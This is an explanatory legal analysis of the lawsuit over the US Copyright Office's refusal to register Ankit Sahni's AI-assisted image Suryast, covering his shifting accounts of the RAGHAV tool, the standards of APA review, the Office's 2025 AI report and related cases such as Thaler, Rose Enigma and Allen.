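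Sahni could not easily have joined the 100. IP & Media Law Updates finds it unclear what the Office would have asked him to disclaim, since the photograph was his and he had chosen the style. On the Board's reasoning, he would have had to disclaim everything the program changed, leaving only the photograph, which the Board treated as another work. An artist who retouches a program's output can disclaim the output and claim the retouching, but Sahni had done no retouching.

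### Sahni's changing accounts

The Board based its decision partly on Sahni's statements, which had changed between his first and last filings and have changed again since.

| Date | Setting | RAGHAV's part, according to Sahni |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | US application | Author of "2-D artwork" |
| April 2022 | Reply to the examiner | "Distinct, disparate and independent" from his own |
| September 2022 | First request | Not an author |
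| March 2023 | Chaturvedi's published interview | More than a tool, with no line between its part and his |
| July 2023 | Second request | An assistive tool, like a camera or photo editor |
| May 2025 | Affidavit in Canada | An author alongside him |
| May 2026 | US complaint | Something he used to "modify" his photograph |

The Board focused on two conflicting descriptions of the program. In April 2022, Sahni said it generates new images, but in July 2023 his lawyer described it as a filter. The Board believed the first description, which matched the research paper Sahni had cited.

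In another footnote, the Board quoted the published remark that RAGHAV chooses the brush strokes and palette, but said it had not based its conclusion on the remark. The Board attributed the words to Sahni, but they are Chaturvedi's summary of what he said. The summary still fits poorly with Sahni's case at the time, because he was asking the Office to recognise him as the only author when Chaturvedi's article appeared on 31 March 2023.

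His aims may explain much of this. A lawyer testing whether a copyright office will accept an AI co-author has good reason to stress what the AI did. After the US Office refused, he had to use the same facts to argue that he was the sole author.

Sahni made his most damaging statement too late for the Board to consider it. In a May 2025 affidavit for the Canadian court, he said it would be "neither accurate, nor honest" to describe himself as the sole author of Suryast. A year later, in passages of the US complaint quoted by PetaPixel, his company called him "the Author".

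## What does the lawsuit claim, and how will the court review the refusal?

The plaintiff is Sahni's company, although the complaint calls Sahni "the Author" and both Moreno and the Copyright Alliance describe the suit as his. For most purposes the difference doesn't matter, but it may matter in court because Sahni applied for registration in his own name and listed himself as the only owner. The company has to show that he later transferred the US copyright to it, which requires a signed document. Neither PetaPixel nor IP & Media Law Updates reports when or how he did so. Failure to prove the transfer would probably delay the case rather than end it, because federal procedure gives a plaintiff time to bring in the real owner.

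### What the company alleges

IP & Media Law Updates describes the suit as an administrative-law challenge rather than a direct copyright case. The company says the Office acted arbitrarily and capriciously by applying a blanket rule against AI without considering the facts about Suryast.

PetaPixel quotes the main factual claims. The company says the base photo established "the baseline creative elements of the work", meaning its scene and layout. It says Sahni then selected "a specific style" and used RAGHAV to add that style's features.

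The company words these passages carefully and does not say in them that Sahni decided where any stroke would go. It presents the photograph and the restyling as stages in making one work, whereas the Review Board treated the photograph as a separate work. The passages also omit the style strength, which the Board had called too trivial to protect.

The Board accepted most of these facts, including that Sahni took the photograph and chose the painting. The two sides mainly disagree about the facts' legal effect. According to PetaPixel, the blog Copyright Lately considers the case "doctrinally more interesting" than Stephen Thaler's.

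### Why Perlmutter is the defendant

The Copyright Act makes the Register responsible for registering or refusing claims, so anyone challenging a refusal sues whoever holds that post. Perlmutter's right to the post has been in dispute since May 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perlmutter v. Blanche*, President Trump removed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, on 8 May and appointed Todd Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, as acting Librarian. Two days later Blanche purported to dismiss Perlmutter and installed Paul Perkins as acting Register. Perlmutter sued, arguing among other things that the president cannot appoint acting officials in legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress.

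The Supreme Court declined on 30 June 2026 to let the president remove Perlmutter for now (CBS News, *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now*, 2026), and she can stay in office while her case is pending (Copyright Alliance, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026*, 2026). The Copyright Alliance also reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill on 8 June to make the Register of Copyrights a presidential appointee whom the Senate must confirm.

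On 18 September a federal judge paused Perlmutter's lawsuit until December because the bill was awaiting Senate approval, according to Law360's *Mealey's Copyright* (2026). The administration has also urged the federal appeals court in Washington to let it remove her while the case proceeds, Law360 reported in *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

The Suryast case can continue whether or not Perlmutter remains Register. When an official sued in an official capacity leaves office, federal procedure automatically substitutes the successor. The dispute over Perlmutter's dismissal also casts no doubt on the Board's authority to refuse the application, because the Board did so 17 months before Blanche tried to dismiss her. However, a new Register could take a different view of AI and offer to reconsider the application.

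### The six-year limit

A person suing the United States under the APA generally has six years after the right to sue arises. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this period starts when final agency action injures the plaintiff. The Board issued its final refusal on 11 December 2023, so the deadline is 11 December 2029. The company sued on 8 May 2026, more than three and a half years before the deadline.

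The suit would be on time even if a judge counted from the examiner's first refusal in June 2022. The company would also have met the Copyright Act's separate three-year limit for civil actions by about seven months, though that limit mostly matters in infringement cases.

### What the judge may look at

Section 701(e) of the Copyright Act makes the Register's actions subject to the APA. The company needs that provision because courts have held that the Library of Congress, which includes the Office, is not an "agency" under the APA. Under the APA, a court must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The judge normally decides the case from the agency's file and the lawyers' briefs, without a jury or live testimony.

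The file, which lawyers call the administrative record, consists of what the Office had when it decided: the application, the picture, Sahni's 17-page description of RAGHAV, his lawyer's two requests for reconsideration and the Office's own letters. Neither side can normally add new evidence about what Sahni did.

This rule counted against Thaler in his own case. He had told the Office that his machine made its picture autonomously, but in court he said that he had instructed and directed it. The trial judge in Washington ruled in 2023 that it was too late to change his account. Sahni is better placed, because he told the Office in July 2023 that RAGHAV was a tool and that he had made the creative decisions.

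Under the same rule, government lawyers will struggle to defend the refusal with what Sahni said about sole authorship in his Canadian affidavit, because he swore it 17 months after the Board's decision. The rule also prevents Sahni from revealing the style strength now, or from showing that he compared twenty settings if he never told the Office that he had.

Decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, bind the Los Angeles court. The Ninth Circuit allows a few exceptions, including one for evidence that a judge needs to understand technical terms or a complex subject. An expert might therefore explain neural style transfer to the judge, but the company could not use the expert to give a new account of how Sahni made this picture.

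### How the judge tests the decision

The judge first asks whether the Board's refusal was reasonable, not whether Suryast deserves a certificate. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the leading case on what "arbitrary" means, the Supreme Court said that an agency must examine the relevant facts and connect them rationally to its decision. A decision fails if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. A judge who would have registered the picture may still have to uphold a refusal that the Board reasonably explained.

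Agencies do lose on this ground. In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, threw out a decision by the Copyright Royalty Board, a separate body, on how to divide cable retransmission payments for 2014 to 2017. Law360's *DC Circ. Says Copyright Board Must Explain Allocations* reports that the court faulted the last step of the calculation, because the Royalty Board had evaluated its methods of valuing the claims but never explained how it combined the results. A missing explanation is easier to spot in a calculation than in a judgement about creativity.

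The judge must also assess the refusal only by the reasons the agency gave when it decided. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), in which the Supreme Court refused to uphold a decision by the securities regulator on grounds the regulator had not relied on. Government lawyers must therefore defend the Suryast refusal on the reasons the Board gave in December 2023, and cannot add a new argument, for example that the picture borrows too much from Van Gogh.

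The Board can't have acted arbitrarily by ignoring the Office's January 2025 report, which was published 13 months after the Board's decision. This creates a difficulty for one argument in Sahni's favour. IP & Media Law Updates points out that the Office accepts in the report that copyright can cover human creative selections that a viewer can perceive in an AI output, and that both the photograph and the Van Gogh style are visible in Suryast. The company can still cite the report as the Office's own reading of the Copyright Act, and ask why Suryast falls outside it.

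Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dated from 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled it in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so the judge must now independently decide the best reading of the Act. The judge may still find the Office's view persuasive. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), the weight of that view depends partly on how thoroughly the Office reasoned and whether it has been consistent, so the company can cite changes in the explanation to argue that the Office's view deserves less weight.

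*Loper Bright* did not change how courts review an agency's findings of fact, so the main issues in the Suryast case call for different amounts of deference.

| Issue | How the judge approaches it |
|---|---|
| Whether the base photo and Suryast are one work or two | Decides what the Act's definition means, then checks how the Board applied it |
| What RAGHAV did to the photo | Accepts the Board's findings if the record reasonably supports them |
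| Whether Sahni's choices were creative enough | Reads the legal standard independently, but may give some weight to the Board's judgement of this picture |
| Whether the Board dealt with Sahni's main arguments | Compares the written decision with what his lawyer submitted |

The government may argue for more deference than this. Under section 410, the Register shall register a claim when she "determines" that the material qualifies, and lawyers could read that verb as leaving some judgement to her. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to give an agency that kind of discretion, but the judge would again have to interpret the Act without deferring to the Office to decide whether "determines" does so.

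### Breakout and the Koosh ball

The best-known review of a refusal to register is *Atari Games v. Oman*, which concerned Breakout, an arcade game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of coloured bricks with a paddle. The Office refused to register the game as an audiovisual work because it saw only simple shapes and colours. In 1989 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the Register seemed to have judged the separate screens rather than the game as a whole.

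The Office refused again, and in 1992 the court reversed it again. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, wrote that the refusal was unreasonable given how little creativity *Feist* requires. The designers had chosen the colours of the bricks, a square ball, a paddle that shrinks during play and a set of sounds, and the idea of a paddle game did not dictate that combination. The court returned the matter to the Register to reconsider, rather than ordering a certificate.

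The company can use *Atari* to challenge how the Board divided up Sahni's contribution. The Board set the photograph aside, found the style strength trivial on its own, and then called the remaining combination an idea. A judge who follows Ginsburg's approach might say that the Board should have considered everything together. But the comparison is limited because people had designed every feature of Breakout, and the court had to decide whether they had been creative enough. The Board objects to Suryast mostly because a program supplied the expression. *Atari* is also a D.C. Circuit decision, so it doesn't bind a judge in Los Angeles.

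The Office won a similar case a year before the second *Atari* ruling. In *OddzOn Products v. Oman* (1991), the same appeals court upheld the Office's refusal to register the Koosh ball, a toy made of hundreds of floppy rubber strands. The judges stressed that they were deciding only whether the Register had abused his discretion, not whether the ball had copyright. They expressed no view on how they would rule in an infringement suit, where a court decides for itself whether a work has copyright.

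Sahni's company would have had that advantage if it had found someone copying Suryast and sued them. Both cases predate *Loper Bright*, so a judge today might defer less to the Copyright Office on questions of law than the D.C. Circuit did in 1991.

### Did the Office apply a blanket rule?

The Office has no rule that any use of AI bars registration. The Board's decision mentions about 100 successful applications for works containing AI material. The critics described in IP & Media Law Updates have a narrower rule in mind, that any AI involvement in the expressive elements defeats registration, whatever choices the person made. The 100 registrations are consistent with that rule, because in each one the applicant had disclaimed the AI-generated parts.

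The Board's treatment of the photograph is the company's best evidence. Once the Board set the photograph aside, nothing Sahni did with his camera could support his claim, and almost anyone who puts a photograph through a style transfer program would fail for the same reason unless they retouched the result. The Board did not say what a user of such a program could do before running it to have enough control.

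The changes in the Office's explanation also look suspicious, but they are a weak legal argument against the refusal. Three refusals on three different grounds might suggest that the Office had already settled on the answer and was searching for a reason. However, in *National Association of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife* (2007), the Supreme Court said that an agency does not act arbitrarily merely because senior officials overrule a preliminary view by lower-level staff. The Review Board considers each claim afresh, and the court reviews the Board's decision rather than the examiner's. Sahni also had fair warning of the control test, since the Office published its guidance almost four months before his second request.

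The Board's decision is the main obstacle to the claim. It covers the specific program Sahni used and each of his inputs, and the Board's fallback argument about ordinary filters makes it hard to show that the Board applied a rule aimed at AI. A judge is therefore unlikely to find that the Board ignored the facts.

A predictable result does not prove that the refusal was arbitrary. If the law treats the photograph as a separate work and the choice of a style as an idea, the Office should refuse every similar application. The company needs to show that the Board got the law wrong or missed something particular to this picture.

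A court could find that the Board failed to address an important argument, because it rejected the comparison with a sketch without discussing works that an author prepares over time.

The Board's finding that RAGHAV controlled the placement of the sunset, clouds and building also conflicts with Sahni's description of the program in the record. An explanation that contradicts the evidence is one of the faults named in *State Farm*.

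The government can reply that the Board's mistake about placement made no difference, because the Board could have refused registration on the colours and brush strokes alone. Under the APA, courts must disregard such errors. But this reply works only if the photograph doesn't count towards the authorship of Suryast. If it does count, the layout is Sahni's, and the Board's error concerned the part of the picture that he most clearly made. The company's chances therefore depend less on the blanket-rule claim than on whether the photograph and the finished picture are one work. The judge can interpret the definition of a work without deferring to the Office.

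### What the court could order

If the judge upholds the refusal, the company can appeal to the Ninth Circuit. It could also still sue an infringer, because section 411(a) allows refused applicants to do so. In that suit, authorship would still be open if the judge had found only that the Board was reasonable, as in the Koosh ball case, but a ruling that Sahni is not the author as a matter of law would give the defendant a strong argument.

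If the company wins, the judge will most likely set the refusal aside and send the application back to the Copyright Office. Courts usually let an agency correct its own mistake, so the Office could refuse again for better reasons. After the 1943 *Chenery* ruling, the Securities and Exchange Commission reached the same result with a new explanation, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. The Copyright Office likewise refused Atari a second time after Atari won its first appeal.

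Sending the case back would also be risky for Sahni, because the Office could reopen the record, ask for the style strength and read the Canadian affidavit. According to IP & Media Law Updates, even this narrow victory could still matter to other artists, since the Office would have to assess human control more carefully in each case.

An order to register Suryast is the least likely outcome. A court can compel an agency to do something specific that the law requires, and under section 410 the Register "shall" register a claim that qualifies. But the court could order registration only if the record left the Office with no lawful reason to refuse. Even if the judge held that the base photo counts as part of the work, the Office could still ask Sahni to disclaim the strokes and colours that RAGHAV supplied, and the judge would probably let it consider that before ordering registration.

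### The state of the case

Published reports show no ruling in the case so far. The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (2026) mentions no development, and neither does its June roundup. Law360's list of copyright news for 3 September to 4 November 2026 has no entry on Suryast. These publications cover only notable events, so routine filings or a court schedule could have gone unreported.

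Under the procedural rules, a plaintiff has 90 days to serve the complaint, and the government then has 60 days to respond. Without an extension, its response was due by about 5 October 2026 at the latest. If the government answers rather than asking the judge to dismiss the suit, it will normally file the administrative record, and both sides will then ask the judge to decide the case on that record. Jason Allen's Colorado lawsuit against the Copyright Office, over a picture he made with the AI program Midjourney, had already reached that stage when Sahni's company sued.

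## What does the Office now say about human-made material put into an AI tool?

In January 2025, 13 months after the Review Board turned Suryast down, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) set out how the Office treats works that a person and an AI program made together. The report draws on more than 10,000 public comments, about half of them on whether AI output can have copyright. One passage covers people who put their own work into an AI program, as Sahni did. Read on its own, that passage is more favorable to him than the Board's decision, but it doesn't support everything he asked for.

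### Three groups of works

If AI only assists an author, the author keeps the copyright. Commenters gave examples such as removing a crowd from a scene or making an actor look younger. If AI generates the content entirely, nobody has a copyright in it. Between those extremes, the Office decides case by case, based on what the person contributed.

The Office says that whether a program counts as a tool "depends on how the system is being used, not on its inherent characteristics". The Office looks more closely when the program "makes expressive choices". Suryast belongs in the middle group because RAGHAV determined the strokes and final colours but worked from a photograph Sahni had taken.

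For works in the middle group, the Office considers a person's prompts, any of their own work they put in, and any changes they make to the output. Sahni did not change the output, so his claim depends on how the Office treats prompts and inputs.

### Why prompts are not enough

A prompt is the user's instruction to the program, usually in words. The Office concludes that prompts alone do not make the user an author, given the technology generally available in January 2025.

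The Office relies on copyright disputes between people. A client who gives an artist detailed directions, but has no influence over how the artist carries them out, is not an author of the result. But in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a federal appeals court treated a man as the author of maps that a printer had rescaled and printed for him. He had directed the job in detail, and the printer had not changed the substance of his expression. The Office accepts that AI systems could someday follow instructions as closely as that printer did, but says they do not yet.

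To illustrate the gap between a prompt and its output, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a photo of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, and added a long list of lighting and camera terms. The image showed the cat but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. It also included details the prompt hadn't specified: the cat's breed and pose, and a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

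In the Office's view, revising a prompt many times does not help a user claim copyright in the output, however much effort it takes, because the user is only "re-rolling" the dice and then accepting a result.

Some commenters disagreed. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a person is the author if the output reflects the original conception in their detailed instructions. Others pointed out that Jackson Pollock did not control exactly where his paint landed. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, layers and texture and made every movement himself. It said that what matters is how much control a person had, not whether they could predict the result.

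That reply weakens Sahni's case. The comparison with dice does not fit RAGHAV if it gives the same picture each time from the same inputs. But Sahni could get the same strokes twice without having decided where any of them should go.

The Office does not discuss style images. "The Starry Night" was not Sahni's work, and he used it to show the program what look he wanted, so on the Office's reasoning it resembles a prompt, as does the style strength. Of his three inputs, only the base photo contained his own expression.

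### Expressive inputs and *Rose Enigma*

The Office calls a person's own creative work an expressive input when it is given to an AI tool to alter. It accepts that such an input may be a form of prompt, but says the input contributes "more than just an intellectual conception". The Digital Media Licensing Association, a trade group, had told the Office that a person who puts in her own illustration can foresee a limited range of results. The Kernochan Center, at Columbia Law School, had argued that a chosen starting point limits what the program can do.

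Under the Office's rule, a person whose own copyrightable work is perceptible in the output is the author of "at least that portion" of the output. The copyright covers the perceptible human expression. It may also cover how the person selected and arranged the human and AI material, but not the AI elements on their own.

The Office's example is *Rose Enigma*, by the artist Kris Kashtanova. Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand and gave the drawing to an AI program, along with a prompt for "a young cyborg woman" with flowers coming out of her head, in a photorealistic style. The program returned a realistic picture that kept much of the drawing's design.

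The Office found these parts of the drawing clearly perceptible in the result:

- the mask's outline
- where the nose, mouth and cheekbones sit in relation to it
- how the stems and rosebuds are arranged
- the form and position of the four leaves

Kashtanova disclaimed "any non-human expression", which excluded the realistic, three-dimensional look of the nose, lips and rosebuds, and the lighting and shadows in the background. The Office limited the registration to Kashtanova's "unaltered" pictorial work that a viewer can clearly see and that is "separable" from what the program added.

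The Office must have used "unaltered" to mean that the shapes and their arrangement survived, because the pixels changed when the program turned a drawing into something like a photograph. "Separable" cannot mean that someone could cut the human part out of the picture, since the position of the nose and its realistic shading occupy the same spot. Suryast would fail both tests if the Office took the words literally, but so would *Rose Enigma*.

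The Office dates the registration 21 March 2023, when Sahni's first request for reconsideration was still pending. That is probably the day the Office received Kashtanova's application, so the date does not show whether it approved *Rose Enigma* before or after it refused Suryast.

### "A Single Piece of American Cheese"

Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI image company Invoke, obtained a registration for "A Single Piece of American Cheese" without any drawing or photograph of his own. *Cheese and AI* (Patry, 2025) reports that the Office rejected the image in August 2024 and registered it on 30 January 2025. That was the day after the Office released its report.

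Keirsey discussed registering his AI-assisted work in the Copyright Alliance's *Creator Spotlight with Creative Technologist Kent Keirsey* (November 2026). Invoke (2025) had already described how he made it. He generated an image from a prompt, then used inpainting, in which the program regenerates only the part of a picture that the user marks. He decided where to inpaint and chose among several versions of each part. He made about 35 edits, according to IP Law Group's *A Landmark Ruling*, and Patry says the work took only ten minutes.

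Invoke claimed copyright in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, but not in the parts themselves. *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) explains this as protection for a compilation. The editor of a poetry anthology has a similar copyright, which covers the choice and order of the poems but not the poems themselves.

A 2025 post on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *AI generated image received copyright registration based on selection coordination and arrangement*, criticises the distinction between ordinary prompts and prompts used for inpainting. It argues that any minimally creative selection or arrangement should count, "through whatever means" the person made it. Sahni's choice of a photograph and a painting would have a better chance under that test.

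Sahni has little chance of succeeding as Keirsey did under the Office's own test. The *Compendium* says that selecting only two or three elements is generally too little, and Sahni combined two pictures. He also placed nothing within the finished image and, as far as the record shows, did not choose among several results. Keirsey persuaded the Office to reverse its refusal with a recording of his whole process, while Sahni never told the Office what style strength he used.

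The number of registrations for works with AI material has grown quickly. The Board counted about 100 in 2023, and the Office reported "hundreds" in January 2025. *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026) reports more than 6,000 by April 2026. If the Office receives half a million applications a year, that is roughly one in 250 of all applications since its March 2023 guidance. The total does not show how many applicants started with their own photograph or drawing, or how many applications the Office refused.

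Applicants followed the Office's guidance for the 6,000 works, so disclosing and disclaiming AI material remained the normal route in 2026. In its 2025 report, the Office also promised more registration guidance and an updated *Compendium*. In its *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Copyright Alliance predicted that both would reflect the *Rose Enigma* example within months. Examiners use the *Compendium* to decide claims, so an entry on expressive inputs would be important to Sahni if the court sent his application back.

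### Suryast, element by element

The Office says that copyright in a nature photograph rests mainly on the photographer's choice of angle, location, speed and exposure. Sahni can therefore claim copyright in how he photographed the sunset and the building, but not in the sunset or the building itself, and only to the extent that a viewer can still see his choices in Suryast.

| Element | What survives from the photograph | What RAGHAV added | Likely result under the 2025 report |
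|---|---|---|---|
| Roofline | Its position and angle, and the slatted fence | Painted edges and texture | Sahni can claim the position and angle |
| Sun | Its place above the roof, as the focal point | Its painted appearance | Sahni can claim the placement |
| Clouds | Their rough position | Swirling shapes | Doubtful, because the outlines changed |
| Proportion of sky | The upper two thirds | Nothing | Sahni can claim it as part of the composition |
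| Colour | A starting point only | The final colours | Sahni should disclaim it |
| Brushwork | Nothing | Every stroke | Sahni should disclaim it |

The roofline is Sahni's best example. Its outline survives much as the outline of Kashtanova's mask does, and its shape depends on where he stood to take the photo. He also chose to take it when the sun was starting to dip below the roofline.

The clouds are a harder case. Their arrangement at that moment is part of the photograph, but the program reshaped them, and the registration for *Rose Enigma* covers only "unaltered" human work. The proportion of sky is easy to see in Suryast, but many landscape photographers give the sky two thirds of the frame, so that choice alone is close to an unprotected idea.

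The program determined the image's colour and brushwork. In the U.S. Copyright Office's announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, Perlmutter said that copyright should not extend to material "whose expressive elements are determined by a machine". Sahni's choice of "The Starry Night" does not change this, because it worked like a prompt.

Suryast is a somewhat weaker case than *Rose Enigma*. Kashtanova invented the lines in her drawing, while Sahni photographed a building and a sky that already existed. More of his photo's layout may have survived in the AI image, though he invented less of it. Still, the creativity requirement is low, and an ordinary photograph usually meets it.

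The report therefore suggests that Sahni could obtain a limited registration, claiming the composition of his photograph as it appears in Suryast and disclaiming "colours, brush strokes and texture generated by artificial intelligence". IP & Media Law Updates had asked what he would have to leave out, and this disclaimer would specify it.

### Is the photograph still a separate work?

In 2023 the Board took a different view. It treated the photograph as a separate work, which Sahni could register only by itself.

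That view is hard to reconcile with *Rose Enigma*. Kashtanova's drawing also existed before the program altered it, and the Office calls the drawing itself "a copyrightable work." If the Office had excluded the drawing as a separate work, nothing would have remained to register, because Kashtanova had disclaimed everything the program added.

The Office registered the older, human material in *Rose Enigma* and excluded the new material, whereas for an ordinary derivative work it examines only the new material. The Office says the protection is "analogous" to that in a derivative work but does not explain this difference.

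In a footnote, the Office distinguishes the two pictures by saying that Suryast, unlike *Rose Enigma*, "did not clearly show" the work that the applicant had put into the tool. The Office cites the last pages of the Board's decision, but the Board made no such finding there. The Board considered who controlled the sunset, clouds and building. When it rejected Sahni's argument about the photograph, it even referred to "expressive elements that also appear in the Work". The Office also says in the footnote that RAGHAV was trained on "The Starry Night", but Sahni had supplied the painting as the style image.

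In July 2023, Sahni's lawyer argued that Suryast was not "substantially similar" to the photograph. This gave the Office better support for its distinction, because it can now question how the photograph's expression can be clearly perceptible in Suryast.

Its most persuasive reply is that Sahni claimed the whole image, whereas Kashtanova disclaimed what the program added. The government has made a similar point against Jason Allen, who refused to disclaim the AI-generated parts of his Midjourney picture. It can argue that the Board had to decide the claim Sahni made, not a narrower one he might have made.

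But the Board also wrote, in the same decision, that the Office will register a person's contributions to a mixed work if they are creative enough. The company can rely on that statement without the later report. The Board never considered whether the composition alone could support a limited claim to Suryast, because it had already ruled out the photograph.

Sahni could test the point without waiting for the court by filing a new application for Suryast that disclaims the colours and strokes. He would have to give up his claim to most of what makes the image look different from his photograph.

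## What have US courts decided about authorship of works made with AI?

No federal appeals court has decided how much a person must contribute to an AI-made picture to count as its author. Stephen Thaler's appeal concerned a picture that he said a machine had made by itself. In Colorado, Jason Allen is asking a trial judge to decide whether writing prompts is enough. Neither case binds the judge in Los Angeles, who must follow the Ninth Circuit. That court's best-known rulings on non-human creators are about a book attributed to spirits and photographs taken by a monkey.

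### Spirits, a monkey and a software client

In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), both sides believed that celestial beings had written *The Urantia Book*, a religious text first published in 1955. A psychiatrist's patient had supposedly passed on the beings' teachings. The psychiatrist and a few followers, known as the Contact Commission, asked the beings questions and collected the answers. Kristen Maaherra distributed the whole text on computer disks and argued that the foundation's copyright was invalid because the book had no human author.

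The Ninth Circuit ruled for the foundation. It agreed with Maaherra that copyright does not protect the "creations of divine beings" and that the book needed some human creativity. It found enough human creativity in how the commission had selected and arranged the teachings. The members had chosen the questions that shaped the structure of each paper and the order of the papers.

A copyright in selection and arrangement is narrow. Someone who took a few of the teachings and put them in a different order might not have infringed it, but Maaherra had copied the entire book. The judges also said that copyright law did not expressly require a "human" author and that computer-generated works were controversial. The case did not involve such a work, and the judges did not say how they would treat one.

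The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in Allen's case, relies on *Urantia*. It quotes the requirement of human creativity but does not mention that the foundation won. The Ninth Circuit counted the commission's questions, which were a little like prompts, towards authorship, but only of the book's structure.

Sahni can cite the case to show that a person may have a copyright in how a work is organised even if its details came from elsewhere. The base photo supports this argument better than his choices of painting and strength setting, because it largely determined the layout of Suryast, while those choices had very little effect on it.

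*Naruto v. Slater* (2018) began with photographs that a crested macaque in Indonesia took of itself in 2011 with a camera that the wildlife photographer David Slater had left unattended. Slater published the pictures in a book. The animal rights group PETA sued him on behalf of the monkey, Naruto, claiming that Naruto owned the copyright.

PETA lost because the Copyright Act does not authorise animals to sue. The judges pointed to its provisions on an author's spouse and children, which "imply humanity". Because the ruling was about who may sue, they did not have to decide whether Slater was the author. He had said that he set up the camera for the monkeys to use. A ruling on that claim would have helped show whether someone who arranges the conditions for a picture can be its author.

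An older Ninth Circuit case about software, *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), may matter more for Suryast. A company's representative told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data, but wrote none of the code. The court held that she was not an author because she had only described what the program "should do or look like".

Sahni's choice of "The Starry Night" resembles that kind of description, but his photograph differs because it was already a finished piece of expression when he gave it to RAGHAV.

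### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

Thaler applied in November 2018 to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture of railway tracks surrounded by flowers. He named his Creativity Machine as the only author, said the picture "lacked traditional human authorship", and claimed the copyright as the machine's owner. The US Copyright Office refused in August 2019. Beryl Howell, a federal judge in Washington, upheld the refusal four years later, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright" (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

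The D.C. Circuit also upheld the Copyright Office's refusal in Thaler v. Perlmutter in March 2025. Judge Patricia Millett based her reasoning on the text of the Copyright Act, which does not define "author" but has several provisions that make little sense if the author is a machine. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. After the author's death, a widow, widower, children or grandchildren can exercise some of the author's rights. An application must also give the author's nationality or domicile.

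Thaler objected that many human authors have no children, for example, and still get copyright. Millett replied that the Act as a whole assumes a human author, and that she was not treating each of these features as a requirement.

Thaler's stronger objection, presented on the website of the Artificial Inventor Project, which takes his side, was that the Act has accepted non-human authors such as corporations for more than a century. Under the rule on works made for hire, a film studio can be the legal author of a script that its employee wrote. Millett pointed to the wording of that rule, under which the employer "is considered" the author. Congress could treat a company as the author for legal purposes without supposing that it had written anything, and a human employee usually still creates the work.

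The court did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, because the Copyright Act was enough to settle the case. It also did not decide how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI for it to qualify for copyright. Thaler argued on appeal that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court declined to consider this argument because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office.

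In a passage useful to Sahni, Millett wrote that the author must be a human being, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", rather than the machine. This wording allows a user to be an author but does not specify what the user must have done.

Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the Office had added words to the Act and that the D.C. Circuit's reading would leave photographs without copyright. The second argument was weak because photographers can normally point to their own choices. Solicitor General John Sauer, for the government, told the justices that the case raised no "broader question" about registering works made with AI. Government lawyers will therefore have trouble arguing in Los Angeles that *Thaler* settles Sahni's case.

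The Supreme Court declined on 2 March 2026 to hear the appeal and gave no reasons. The Court takes a case if at least four of the nine justices vote to hear it, and it turns down the great majority of requests. A refusal sets no precedent and does not show what the justices think of the lower court's ruling, so Bomboy goes too far when he writes that they "agreed" with Sauer and the appeals court. The D.C. Circuit's decision binds the federal trial court in Washington, and judges elsewhere may follow it if they find it persuasive.

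### Allen and his 624 prompts

Allen, unlike Thaler, says he is the author of his picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which shows figures in elaborate dress in a grand hall. It won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and he applied to register it that September without mentioning AI. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026) reports that the Office already knew from publicity about the prize how he had made it.

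Allen told the examiner that he had entered prompts into Midjourney "at least 624 times". Each time, the program returned a grid of four pictures. He chose one, had the program produce four variations on it, and accepted one of those. He enlarged it, used Photoshop to fix flaws and adjust cosmetic details, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

He would not show the Office his prompts, comparing disclosure to "explaining a magic trick". He said only what kinds of things they specified, such as the overall subject, tone, use of colour, composition and "style/era".

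The examiner accepted that Allen had added "new creative authorship" after Midjourney produced the picture, and offered to consider registering that part if he disclaimed the rest. Allen declined, and the Office refused the whole application. Its Review Board issued the final refusal in September 2023, three months before it refused to register Suryast. Allen sued in Colorado a year later (No. 1:24-cv-02665).

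Allen asked the judge on 25 August 2025 to decide the case in his favour without a trial. According to passages that the government quotes from his motion, he argues that "luck-based creation has a long history of protectability", especially in photography. A photographer can get copyright in a picture that depended on a lucky moment, so in his view some randomness in Midjourney should not disqualify him. He also says the Office turned "musings" by the Register in 1965 into a legal requirement.

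Allen relies on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings that copied old paintings. The appeals court said in passing that if a clap of thunder startled a copyist and produced an accidental variation, the copyist could adopt it and claim copyright. Allen says he adopted Midjourney's picture in the same way.

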